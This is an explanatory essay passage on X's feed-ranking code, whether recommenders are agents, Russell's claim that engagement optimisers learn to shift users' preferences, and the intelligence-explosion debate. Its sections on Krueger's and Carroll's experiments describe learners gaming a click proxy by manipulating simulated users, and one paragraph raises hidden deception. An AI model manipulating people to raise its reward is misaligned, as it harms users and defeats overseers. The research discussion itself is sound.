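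The weights in X's code multiply the predicted chance that a viewer will like or report a post, not the number of likes or reports it has received. X's engineers added a comment to the code explaining this after some readers divided the size of the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Antipov adds that the average predicted chance of a report is less than a thousandth of the chance of a like, so reports need a large weight to matter.

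Kumari, in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, reports that X withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, so that spammers could not learn to evade them.

The company has also changed which responses it counts. In 2023 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* that he was glad the formula seemed to leave out how long people linger on a post, since people linger over trashy posts they would never choose to share. The August 2026 code gives 0.004 points for each second of predicted viewing. In October Musk announced further models to predict viewing time and to find posts that people read to the end, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time*. X has not disclosed how much influence these models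 will have.

### Recommendation as a kind of writing

Phoenix scores posts that an earlier stage has picked out. Some recommenders from 2025 and 2026 combine selection and scoring by generating recommendations much as a chatbot generates text. Engineers give each video a short code, and similar videos get codes that begin alike. Two clips of the same bicycle race might be 12-7-88 and 12-7-31. A user's history becomes a long sequence of codes, and the model predicts the next code.

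The Chinese video company Kuaishou put a system of this kind, called OneRec, into its app in 2025. Google researchers have adapted a Gemini language model to recommend YouTube videos in a similar way. These systems don't need a published list of weights to choose a video, but the company that builds one still has to decide what it learns to aim for. Kuaishou's engineers trained OneRec partly with a second model that scores its suggestions by how users would probably respond. That objective is harder to read than X's table of weights.

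### The model on its own

The ranking software does one narrow job at a scale no group of people could match. Twitter's 2023 system ran about 5 billion times a day and took less than 1.5 seconds per run. A person who spent five seconds on each of 1,500 candidate posts would need just over two hours to produce one feed. Producing 5 billion feeds a day this way would take about 1.3 billion people working eight-hour days.

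The judgment behind each feed is probably much less impressive. If a user's sister had an afternoon to pick ten posts, the user might well enjoy them more than the ones in the feed. Phoenix also can't do any other task. It can predict that somebody will reply to a post about the president of Brazil, but it can't answer a question about who the president is.

A model that ranks posts arguably meets the textbook definition of an agent that Kuipers uses, because it perceives and acts, as a thermostat does. Pettit requires more, including that a system pursue goals in circumstances nobody planned for. If users started leaving for a rival app, the model would keep ranking posts for those who remained. It could not buy the rival or cut the price of advertisements, or even detect that the rival exists. A model trained to maximise people's use of an app over many months would come closer to agency,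 because it could increase that use by changing their habits.

There is little reason to think the model has experiences. It lacks even the self-monitoring and self-reports that Schwitzgebel attributes to the United States. Its relation to Grok adds little evidence, because a network trained to predict likes does not acquire whatever a chatbot gains from training on books and conversations. AI-written search answers make the question harder, since they come from models that can talk about themselves. But whether those models have experiences is a question about language models, and it would arise even if none were connected to a search engine.

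### The model and the company

The answer changes if we count the people who tune the system as part of it. Vendrov and Nixon describe recommendation this way, as an optimisation process that involves thousands of engineers, machine learning and a large share of the world's computing power.

This larger system can do many things the model can't. It can respond to a rival. It can also obey a new law, and JOPR found an example in X's code, a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections. The system can even change its own objective. In July 2026, X decided to give more prominence to replies from people a user already follows (Moon, 2026, *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*). Narayanan points out that Twitter stored its weights separately from the rest of the code because it needed to change them so often.

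A company may well be a group agent, and if X is one, then the company and the model together are an agent too. But X is an awkward example, because it is hard to imagine it dismissing Musk the way Apple dismissed Steve Jobs. If the company's aims are just Musk's aims, the combined system may be an agent only in the sense that a person using a powerful tool is one.

Even a powerful owner does not choose everything the feed does. Technology companies commonly try a change on a sample of users and keep it if the numbers they track go up. After several years of this, a feed may have tendencies that nobody designed and nobody in the company can fully explain. That makes the company less like a person carrying out a plan, but it does not give the company experiences. The arguments about whether companies can feel anything are much the same whatever they make.

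### Everyone who uses it

Users and creators respond to the ranking as well. A creator who learns that replies count for a lot will end posts with a question. A user who keeps clicking "not interested" under football videos will see fewer of them. Because of this feedback, Narayanan argues, nobody can infer a post's reach from its score. Twitter multiplied paying subscribers' scores by two to four in 2023, but their reach could have grown by less or more. A study of nearly 5,000 X users, summarised in Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), suggests that the feed can also shift users' political views.

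The line between the company and its users isn't sharp either. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reports that Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, said the company's engineers will consider code changes proposed by the public.

With its users included, the system can do almost anything that hundreds of millions of people can do. When a bridge collapses, somebody posts a video within minutes, and a structural engineer in another country explains what failed. But, as with a large firm, crediting the system with everything one member knows would make the test too easy. The joint system's own contribution is to find that engineer's post among millions and show it to people who want to read it, which is still more than any individual can do.

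Like the scientific community, this larger system is not a group agent. Creators want attention, the company wants revenue, and users mostly want something interesting to read. The three have no procedure for reaching joint judgments.

It is harder to rule out by argument that the system could have experiences. Information passes among its members far faster than it does through academic journals, so if feeling depends on integration, the system might be a better candidate than science. Under Kammerer's rule, a group has no experiences if it works only because its members think about the group. That rule may not exclude the system, because most users think about the posts and not about X. Still, the system has no unified account of itself, and the case that it has feelings is about as weak as the case that science does.

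### When an objection counts as a vote

Like the scientific community, a feed combines the judgments of many people who are mostly pursuing their own ends, but it uses those judgments differently. Suppose somebody posts that a common food dye causes memory loss, and a chemist replies that the study behind it used a thousand times the normal dose. In science, that objection should weaken the claim if it holds up. Twitter's 2023 formula scored the post higher in the chemist's feed the more likely she was to reply, and it gave her reply the same weight whether she would praise the post or criticize it.

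PageRank has the same weakness, since a link from an angry review counts as much as a link from an admirer. Citation counts, which scientists use to judge one another's careers, have it too. But scientists can repeat an experiment or check a proof, and a claim that fails these tests is supposed to lose support however often people mention it. That doesn't always happen, as Wakefield's claims about the MMR vaccine showed.

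A feed also doesn't need its users to agree. Physicists who measure different masses for the same particle have to find out who is wrong, whereas two X users with opposite views about the dye can each get posts that suit them. This is harmless for music, where there is no single right answer. When there is one, the feed also makes it harder to find, because people respond to posts that the ranking has already put in front of them. Like voters who have all read the same newspaper, they no longer judge independently, so a million likes may contain little more information than a few hundred.

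A platform can choose a rule closer to the scientific one. X's Community Notes system attaches a correction to a post only if people who have usually disagreed with one another rate the correction as helpful. This rule still relies on users' ratings instead of testing the correction directly, but it is harder for one like-minded crowd to satisfy. The same users with the same opinions can therefore produce quite different collective judgments, depending on how the company combines their ratings.

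### One mind or a firm's tool?

The best argument for seeing one mind here treats the software, the company and the users as a single system. That system takes in billions of clicks, stores a representation of each user, predicts what people will do, acts on the predictions and learns from the results. No single person directs all this. Engineers adjust the weights, but in response to the same measurements, and a platform that ignored those measurements might lose its users to one that didn't. On this view, engineers are part of the system as neurons are part of a brain. Creators can also often predict what "the algorithm" will promote by assuming that it wants replies, and Pettit's test of agency is whether a system can be successfully interpreted in this way.

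But a creator's prediction usually rests on one fact, that the formula gives replies a high weight, and it fails as soon as X changes that weight. The recommender does nothing to protect its old objective. If X set the reply weight to zero, the same model would rank posts by the other responses. People's goals change too, but a person who wants something normally makes some effort to keep getting it. When users leave or a government threatens a fine, it is the managers who notice, argue about what to do and change the software.

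So the case for seeing these systems as tools inside a firm is stronger, at least for those X has described. This view also explains the apparent wishes of "the algorithm", which mostly reflect what the company chose to measure. The company may not have foreseen the results of that choice, and may find them hard to give up if they are profitable.

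## Do recommender systems show that a powerful optimiser works against its users?

A feed that ranks posts by predicted likes and replies is optimised for a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people actually want. Companies use proxies such as clicks because they can't measure how glad people are afterwards. Clicks usually match what people want, since someone who clicks on a video about mending a puncture probably has one to mend. They don't match when someone reads a long quarrel between strangers and then regrets it.

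The computer scientist Stuart Russell made a stronger claim in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), in a passage quoted in the forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*. He argues that the best way to get clicks is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", not to show people what they already like. He thinks people with extreme political views are easier to predict, so an algorithm that maximises clicks learns to make views more extreme. He counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. Murray's *Algorithms That Change Us* quotes Russell as adding that these algorithms "aren't particularly intelligent". This matters to people who worry about AI because, if simple software can do this to billions of users, a really intelligent system might do far worse.

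The argument has five steps:

1. The system optimises a proxy, such as clicks.
2. The proxy differs from what users want, so a higher score can leave them worse off.
3. What the system shows people can change them.
4. The system learns to change people in ways that raise its score.
5. A more capable system would do this more effectively.

A sweet shop that sells people more sugar than they think they should eat illustrates the second step. It would illustrate the fourth if it adjusted its recipes to increase its customers' taste for sugar. People often present evidence for the second step as if it supported the fourth, which is a much stronger claim because it involves manipulation.

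### Do people want what they click on?

Smitha Milli and colleagues tested the second step on Twitter. They asked users about posts chosen by the platform's engagement ranking and posts from a chronological feed. Users did not prefer the political posts that the ranking chose. The ranking also favoured angry posts and posts hostile to the other side. When the researchers ranked posts by what users said they wanted, hostility fell, but the feeds may have become more one-sided.

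People can also be wrong about what they want. Many ask for documentaries and then enjoy gossip. Still, a company that claims to give users what they want should be troubled if users say they don't want the posts it picks.

Time spent on a platform is harder to interpret. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that replaced the ranked feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with reverse-chronological ones for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms. The ranking may have kept them there longer than they wanted, or the chronological feed may have bored them. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that they spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, which fits the boredom explanation at least as well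 as the other.

A chronological feed is not a good standard for what people want either. According to Iyer, it cut the share of uncivil content on Facebook by almost half, but increased the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds.

### Can a feed change what people think?

The Facebook and Instagram experiment found no significant change in political knowledge, in how far apart people were on the issues, or in affective polarisation, which is dislike of the other party and its supporters. Two related experiments on Facebook also found no measurable effect on polarisation. One cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third, and the other removed reshared posts.

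These results are only partly reassuring. The studies lasted just three months, and participants still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were ranked. Facebook's owner, Meta, also collaborated on the research. Michael Wagner, the academic who monitored the project, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

Participants had also used ranked feeds before the experiment began, and switching the ranking off may not undo its earlier effects. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested this by switching the ranking on as well as off. In the summer of 2023, without X's cooperation, they randomly assigned US users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. 4,965 people completed the study.

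Before the experiment, 76 per cent of participants used the ranked feed. Those who switched from it to the chronological feed showed no significant change in political attitudes, as on Facebook. But those who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative on policy priorities, the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. For example, 25 per cent of them considered the investigations unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

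On a combined index of these opinions, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, roughly enough to move somebody from the middle of a line of 100 people to 55th place. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, said in PsyPost's *X’s feed algorithm shifts users’ political opinions to the right* that such effects are small by the usual conventions. But she added that they appeared within seven weeks, and people have used ranked feeds for years. Nobody knows whether the effect keeps growing.

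The researchers also found a likely reason why switching the ranking off did so little. The ranking showed people more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow those accounts. Turning the ranking off does not undo those follows. In chronological order, these users' feeds would have contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

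This is good evidence that a real feed can shift opinions, though the main result depends on only about 1,200 people who had chosen the chronological feed. They may differ from other users in ways a survey doesn't capture. The result also comes from one platform in one summer. Neither switch had a detectable effect on partisanship, affective polarisation or life satisfaction.

Researchers can get a larger effect on hostility by ranking feeds for that purpose. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to find posts on X that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to political opponents. For ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, they moved these posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people. Those who saw fewer of them felt less negative about the other party,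 and those who saw more felt more negative. The researchers said the shift was about as large as three years of normal change in the United States, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*.

A ten-day experiment can't show whether such a change lasts. Piccardi and colleagues also chose which posts to move, so their experiment shows how ranking can affect hostility but doesn't measure the effect of X's own ranking. The result is still enough to support Russell's third step.

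It is hard to separate the effect of YouTube's recommendations from people's own choices. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues therefore gave automated accounts the viewing histories of real users. Some accounts then watched what the real users went on to watch, and others only followed recommendations. On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan material, especially if their histories contained a lot of it. People who watched a lot of partisan videos were apparently finding most of them themselves. Gauthier and colleagues likewise note that earlier studies of YouTube and Google's search engine found little evidence of "filter bubbles", in which people see only what they agree with. But automated accounts have no opinions to change, so Hosseinmardi's experiment tests only what YouTube recommends, not how its recommendations affect people.

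### When does it pay to change people?

The fourth step is that a system learns to influence people because doing so raises its score. Whether that can happen depends on how engineers train the system. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied the problem with very small examples in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is any change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. Such a change can be good, as when a collision-warning system helps drivers avoid the crashes it predicts.

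In their terms, an incentive to cause such a change is present if the change would improve the system's score. The incentive is hidden if the system would not learn to act on it even with unlimited training. One of their tests is a game that a learner plays against its own previous move. With its payoffs rescaled into clicks, the game could describe a feed that shows one user either a varied page or a page of outrage each day:

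| | Varied page today | Outrage page today |
|---|---|---|
| Varied page yesterday | 5 clicks | 4 clicks |
| Outrage page yesterday | 7 clicks | 6 clicks |

The varied page gets one more click today than outrage does, whatever the user saw yesterday. But showing outrage today adds two clicks tomorrow, because it leaves the user easier to please. A feed that always shows varied pages gets 5 clicks a day, and one that always shows outrage gets 6. A learner that counts only today's clicks should therefore choose the varied page, but one that weights tomorrow's clicks at more than half of today's should choose outrage.

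Krueger and colleagues set their learners to count only the current reward, and ordinary training methods nearly always produced the equivalent of the varied page. They then trained a population of learners side by side, regularly replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of the learners then chose the equivalent of outrage, although none was planning ahead. A learner that showed outrage yesterday gets 6 or 7 clicks today, while one that showed a varied page gets 4 or 5, so the first is more likely to be copied. Larger populations and more frequent copying made the outrage choice more common.

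Even a single learner sometimes failed the test. In three of five runs, Q-learning, a method that estimates how much reward each action brings, kept choosing the equivalent of outrage 80 to 90 per cent of the time. A learner that usually repeats its last choice mostly gets 5 clicks from varied pages and 6 from outrage, so it can credit today's page with clicks that yesterday's page caused.

The copying experiment resembles the trials companies use to choose between versions of a feed. If a new version changes users' tastes in a way that raises profit during a trial, the company may keep it for the extra profit without knowing that tastes have changed. Krueger and colleagues didn't study such trials, but their results suggest that a company could select for manipulation even if its model optimises only for the next click.

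The researchers tried to prevent the problem by rotating learners among different copies of the game, so that no learner benefited from its own earlier influence. This mostly worked in the small tests but not in a toy news recommender. There, seeing an article made readers more interested in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw came back less often. Copying the best learners improved predictions faster, but it also changed readers' interests more and shifted the mix of readers faster, until usually only one type was left. A feed can therefore get better at predicting its users by driving away the ones it predicts badly, without changing anyone's interests.

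So the incentive varies with the kind of training:

- Training on a fixed record of past clicks gives a model no reason to change people, because its predictions can't alter the record.
- Training on responses to the model's own feed, one response at a time, makes influence potentially profitable but usually hides this from the model.
- Choosing among versions by their results over days or weeks can reveal the incentive.
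- Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward, encourages such influence directly if the reward is long-run engagement and users' tastes can be shifted in a profitable direction.

X's ranking model belongs mainly to the second kind, since it predicts responses to single posts, but the company may add the third kind when it chooses among versions of the model. Some companies have also tried the fourth. According to a reply to the forum post about Russell's claim, Facebook has experimented with reinforcement learning to decide which notifications to send, though it is unclear how far into the future that system optimised.

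### Manipulating simulated users

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), including Russell, built a more detailed version of his scenario in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Their simulated users' preferences drift towards what the users expect the feed to offer. Some preferences also make users choose less randomly, so a feed can get more engagement from them.

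The researchers trained one feed to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise long-term engagement. They then scored the items users chose by the users' preferences at the time, by their original preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed with a random feed. The third measure is a rough attempt to account for changes in taste that would have happened anyway.

| What the feed maximises | By preferences at the time | By original preferences | By preferences under a random feed |
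|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run engagement plus the other two measures | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The second feed got 31 per cent more engagement than the first by pushing users towards one set of preferences. The content they ended up choosing had slightly negative value when judged by their original preferences. The first feed, which wasn't trained to look ahead, pushed users the same way but less strongly, so a system can change people's preferences without that training.

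The third feed was also rewarded for choices that users would have valued with their original preferences or after using a random feed. It changed people much less, but got 30 per cent less engagement than the second feed. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, though a company that depends on advertising probably wouldn't.

They also propose checking a feed before release by training a model of users on past records and trying the feed on that model. This method ranked the feeds correctly but overestimated the scores of the manipulative ones. One feed had an estimated score of 7.17 on the three measures combined, but scored only 3.36 when tested on the simulated users themselves. A company could easily be misled if it used the method to decide whether a feed was safe enough, and not just which of two feeds was safer.

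The simulation shows that Russell's mechanism can work if real people resemble the simulated users. Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose conditions in which manipulation would be rewarded, and they say real settings may differ.

### Has a real feed learned to manipulate people?

None of the experiments on real platforms answers this question. To show manipulation in Russell's sense, researchers would have to find that a system favours some posts because of how they change users, and not just because people click on them. They would need to compare posts that get the same number of clicks today but affect later clicks differently. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice.

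A simpler explanation for the opinion shift on X is that a system that merely promoted popular posts could change people's opinions as a side effect. Posts in the ranked feed had received nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed, and posts by political activists appeared more often. Gauthier and colleagues point out that the owner's preferences may also play a part, although an earlier study found that Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing content in 2016, well before Elon Musk bought the company.

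The results of the X experiment also don't quite match Russell's account. If the feed were making people more extreme to make them easier to predict, we would expect Democrats to move left as Republicans moved right. Democrats' views hardly changed, though the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

The forum post about Russell's claim questions whether today's algorithms could learn such a strategy at all, because changing people is hard and any benefit might be hidden by random variation and the much larger gains from showing people what they already like. An example with invented numbers suggests that random variation alone is not a decisive obstacle. Suppose a user sees 100 posts a day and clicks on a tenth of them. If one post makes her 0.01 percentage points more likely to click on each post she sees for the next 30 days, it produces 0.3 extra clicks. That is too small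 to notice in one person, whose monthly total of around 300 clicks will vary by about 16 through luck alone. But comparing two groups of about 24,000 people each could reveal the effect, and large platforms have hundreds of millions of users.

Learning this for many kinds of post and person would be much harder, and a system that optimises only for the next response would gain little from it. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah is sceptical of this style of argument. He writes that armchair theories about technologies with billions of users are only slightly better than guessing. The data he had seen didn't support the idea that feeds trained to maximise time on a platform are a serious concern, but he left open whether recommender systems are a major problem.

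Russell's argument is strongest in its first three steps: feeds optimise proxies, those proxies sometimes favour posts that people say they don't want, and feeds can change opinions. Any of these could justify regulating a platform. The claim that recommenders already manipulate people to raise their own scores is plausible for some kinds of training, but unproven.

### Hoang's case for a grave danger

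The mathematician Lê Nguyên Hoang argued in 2020 that people who fear advanced AI should already fear recommender systems. He started from the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's intelligence does not determine its goals. A system that recommends videos could therefore be dangerous even though its purpose sounds trivial. Hoang considered recommenders the most sophisticated maximisation algorithms of the time, and believed they received much more money and computing power than the language model GPT-3.

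He also thought that people dismiss these systems without understanding them. YouTube was receiving 500 hours of new video every minute, so watching one minute's uploads would take three weeks without sleep. Nobody can look through the data to see what the algorithm has learned from it.

Hoang's best argument is about attention. If everybody follows political scandals during a deadly pandemic, people are less likely to stop it. Hoang said that recommendations accounted for 70 per cent of views on YouTube, which gives the company a great deal of influence over which problems people think about. The argument relies only on the fact that time spent on one subject isn't available for another, so it applies even if a recommender isn't an agent and doesn't change what anybody wants. However, it would take evidence to show that people would otherwise spend that time on pandemics.

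In the forum discussion *Are social media algorithms an existential risk?*, one participant replied to Hoang that an artificial general intelligence could do everything a recommender can and presumably much more. Reasons to fear such an intelligence are therefore not automatically reasons to fear recommenders. This seems right. The orthogonality thesis implies that a capable system isn't safe just because its goal is silly, but the thesis doesn't show that a narrow system is capable. X's ranking model can only rank posts, whatever its objective. Hoang's comparison with GPT-3 is also out of date, since the most capable AI systems are now general-purpose models.

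Another participant gave better reasons to take feeds seriously. Few companies can build such systems on Facebook's scale, and each system selects what to show some three billion people from an enormous number of options. The company has a reason to maximise use over a long period. Early signs of deception might be very hard to notice, especially if nobody in the company is looking for them. These are good arguments for letting outside researchers study feeds, but they don't show that a recommender has the abilities it would need to threaten humanity by itself. It could still make other dangers worse, as Hoang's pandemic example suggests.

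### A practice ground for alignment

Vendrov and Nixon are more hopeful. They argue that work on aligning recommenders, which means getting them to pursue what the people they serve or affect want, would also help align much more capable AI. Recommenders supply huge amounts of human feedback, and researchers can see fairly quickly whether a change works. Firms trying to raise their search rankings and intelligence agencies trying to influence elections also attack recommenders constantly, so they are a hard test of whether a system stays reliable under attack.

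Vendrov and Nixon suggest several improvements. A user could tell her feed that she wants to get fitter, and it would show her slightly more exercise videos. Or the platform could send her a monthly summary of how she divided her time between politics, sport and entertainment, and let her choose a different balance.

They guess that aligning recommenders might solve 1 to 10 per cent of the alignment problem for artificial general intelligence, though Vendrov says he has very low confidence in the numbers. Their estimate of the direct harm is similarly rough. They assume that poor recommendations make people's viewing time on these platforms 1 per cent worse. That time adds up to about 100 million years every year, so the loss would be equivalent to a million years of healthy life. In 2021, after a comment from Shah, they added a note that the evidence of concrete harm was quite weak, but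 said that their main argument didn't depend much on it.

Shah also objects to the main argument. He thinks alignment is difficult mainly because an AI system deliberately pursues aims and makes plans in situations its designers have never seen, which recommenders don't do. He thinks researchers who care about advanced AI would do better to work on it directly. His objection is strong for a recommender that predicts the next click, but weaker for one that learns to maximise engagement over months. Researchers have since been able to practise on chatbots too, which are also widely used and are much closer to the AI they worry about.

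Recommenders are useful for studying the more modest problem of how to choose a better objective and notice when it goes wrong. Vendrov and Nixon themselves warn that success with recommenders could create false confidence if the same methods later fail on more capable systems. A company that can reduce the anger in a feed can also increase it, and some anger is justified. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, a feed designed to keep people calm might have hidden news of how badly the authorities had prepared.

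## Does the history of science show how fast a self-improving intelligence would grow?

Scientists have been improving the tools of science for centuries. Physicists' work on semiconductors, for example, led to the computers on which physicists now run simulations. A recommender that ranks posts can't design a better recommender. But if AI systems come to improve AI the way scientists have improved their tools, the history of science might show how quickly they would do it. In 1965, I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion" in which capability grows rapidly as systems keep improving their own intelligence.

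François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, looked at the same record and concluded the opposite in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*.

### Chollet's argument

Chollet treats civilisation as the problem solver and individual brains as parts of it. He argues that a gifted person who grew up in the jungle without books or teachers would achieve very little, and that nobody today designs an AI system alone. Researchers rely on mathematics, computers and the internet, all of which other people built.

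Civilisation already improves itself, since people use each generation of tools to make the next. Chollet argued that this has produced only linear progress, despite exponentially growing effort. He judged that physicists achieved about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. His explanation is that when one part of a system improves, the other parts hold it back. As knowledge accumulates, for instance, researchers need longer training and specialise more narrowly. He expected AI to become another of civilisation's tools, and progress to continue at roughly the same pace.

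He doesn't deny that systems can improve themselves. In an interview excerpted in AI Podcast Clips' *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he said that people can speed up any problem-solving process, but that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

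Chollet had argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that this average includes worlds without patterns, while ours has many. Someone who predicts a coin's next toss from its past tosses will do well with any biased coin and lose little with a fair one. For example, Laplace's rule of succession gives tails a 1 in 6 chance after four heads and no tails. Someone who always gives heads a 73 per cent chance will do well only with a coin biased that way, so the first method is more general in any world with patterns. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson also objected to Chollet's use of the theorem.

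Chollet also thought that a mind needs a body, an upbringing and a culture. Yudkowsky agreed that every learner needs some experience, but saw no reason why gaining it should take decades. The program AlphaGo Zero played Go against itself for three days and surpassed everything human players had learned about the game.

Chollet argued that if intelligence gave people great power, people with exceptional IQs would take over the world. Yudkowsky answered that all human brains are nearly alike, so we can learn little from the differences between people about what a very different mind could do. Even the cleverest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, but it would be a mistake to infer that humans can't.

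Chollet also claimed that no single AI will be able to build a better one, because no single person can. That would follow if no single system could ever outdo civilisation's combined efforts, but chess and Go programs already have. Yudkowsky took Kasparov's victory over "the World" as a sign that human brains combine inefficiently, since people can exchange ideas only through slow speech and writing.

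He was most puzzled by Chollet's statement that brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. He imagined AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster but have only ordinary computers for their experiments. He guessed that progress might then speed up only 50-fold, but that would still be a very large change.

Chollet wrote that no complex real-world system grows exponentially by improving itself. Yudkowsky refuted this general claim by pointing out that the world economy has done so. But he broadly agreed with Chollet that science has not sped up in recent decades. He blamed bureaucracy and the need to teach each new human everything from scratch, and expected neither to slow down a single AI system. The point about teaching is convincing, since people can copy software, but he gave no evidence for the point about bureaucracy.

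Boaz Barak, another computer scientist, agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains why some people greatly influence history. But he thought science has been accelerating, because scientists use their results to get more results. He expected this to continue through better tools, whether or not anybody simulates a genius. He also thought simulating a large population of average people at high speed would accelerate discovery.

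### Linear on what scale?

Chollet and Barak disagree about whether science is speeding up, partly because scientific progress has no agreed unit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives an example using chess ratings. A player rated 400 points above an opponent has odds of winning of about 10 to 1. If a program gains 50 points a year, its odds of beating its original version are about 10 to 1 after eight years and 100 to 1 after 16. The same improvement is linear when measured by rating and exponential when measured by odds of winning.

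Chollet compares two half-centuries of physics by judging how important their discoveries were, without a scale to measure importance. Economists have tried to do better by studying things they can count.

### Eighteen times the effort

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) defines research productivity as a growth rate, such as the yearly percentage rise in crop yields, divided by the effective number of researchers. The paper calculates that number by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, so a laboratory that spends twice as much only because salaries have doubled counts as the same size.

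Their best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The industry kept up this pace from 1971 to 2014, but by the end it needed about 18 times as many researchers. That factor ranges from 8 to 26 across the industry-wide measures, depending on whose research is counted.

Other fields show similar declines. Research effort on maize seeds rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, while the productivity of that research fell by a factor of 52. In the US economy as a whole, research productivity fell by about 5.3 per cent a year between 1930 and 2015, which halves it every 13 years. Research effort therefore has to grow at the same rate to hold economic growth steady. But on one measure, research on cotton became more productive, and some cancer research did too until the mid-1980s.

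This supports half of Chollet's premise, since people do put in far more effort for the same percentage growth. But that growth is exponential rather than linear. Chip density grew about three million-fold in those 43 years, with 18 times the effort. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

Researchers have also used citations to look for a slowdown. In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Park, Leahey and Funk used an index that treats a paper as disruptive if later papers cite it without citing the work it built on, as if it had replaced that work. If six later papers cite a paper but not its sources, four cite both, and ten cite only the sources, the paper's score is (6 − 4) ÷ 20 = 0.1. The average score fell steeply between 1945 and 2010.

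Holst and colleagues replied in 2024 that much of this fall comes from gaps in the data. A paper whose reference list is missing from the database gets the highest possible score, and older papers are more likely to have missing lists. Park and his co-authors maintain that the decline remains when they account for this. Even if they are right, the index measures how scientists cite one another, which is only loosely related to how much they discover.

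### When ideas produce more researchers

Economists often describe the growth of knowledge with this equation:

rate of new ideas = *S*^λ × *A*^φ

Here *S* is research effort and *A* is the stock of ideas, which in practice means the level of technology. The exponent λ is 1 if twice as many researchers find twice as much, and lower if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ is positive if existing ideas help people find new ones, and negative if past discoveries mainly make new ones harder to find by using up the easy ones.

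When *S* consists of people, their numbers limit growth. If φ is below 1 and the number of researchers grows by *n* per cent a year, the growth rate of *A* settles at λ*n* ÷ (1 − φ). With λ = 1, φ = 0.5 and 1 per cent more researchers a year, technology improves by 2 per cent a year. If the number of researchers stops rising, this growth rate falls towards zero. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) similarly finds, with a fuller model, that population growth ultimately drives long-run growth, while saving more or doing more research mainly raises the level of technology.

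Now suppose that *S* grows in proportion to *A*, because every improvement in AI also provides more or faster AI researchers. The rate of new ideas is then proportional to *A*^(λ+φ), and growth is explosive only if λ + φ exceeds 1. If *A* takes a year to double the first time, later doublings take this long:

| λ + φ | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 year | 4 years | 23 years |
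| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 1.5 | 1 year | 3 months | 16 days |

If the sum stayed at 1.5 forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into about three and a half years. That can't happen in a real system, partly because each round of improvement takes time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that if a round always takes at least some fixed time, such as a month, capability cannot become infinite by any date. It can still grow faster than exponentially, at least until it nears some other limit.

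Figures from Bloom and colleagues allow a rough estimate of φ. If λ is 1, φ is 0.8 for Moore's law, and λ + φ is 1.8, well above the threshold. For the US economy as a whole, φ is −2.4 and the sum is −1.4, far below it. But the threshold matters only where better technology supplies more researchers, which better maize doesn't do. Better chips might supply AI researchers, although companies would still have to build the factories that make the chips.

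### Researchers that can be copied

Human science can't settle what happens when *S* grows along with *A*, because *S* has not grown that way in modern times. A discovery in genetics doesn't create new geneticists, who have to be born, grow up and study for years.

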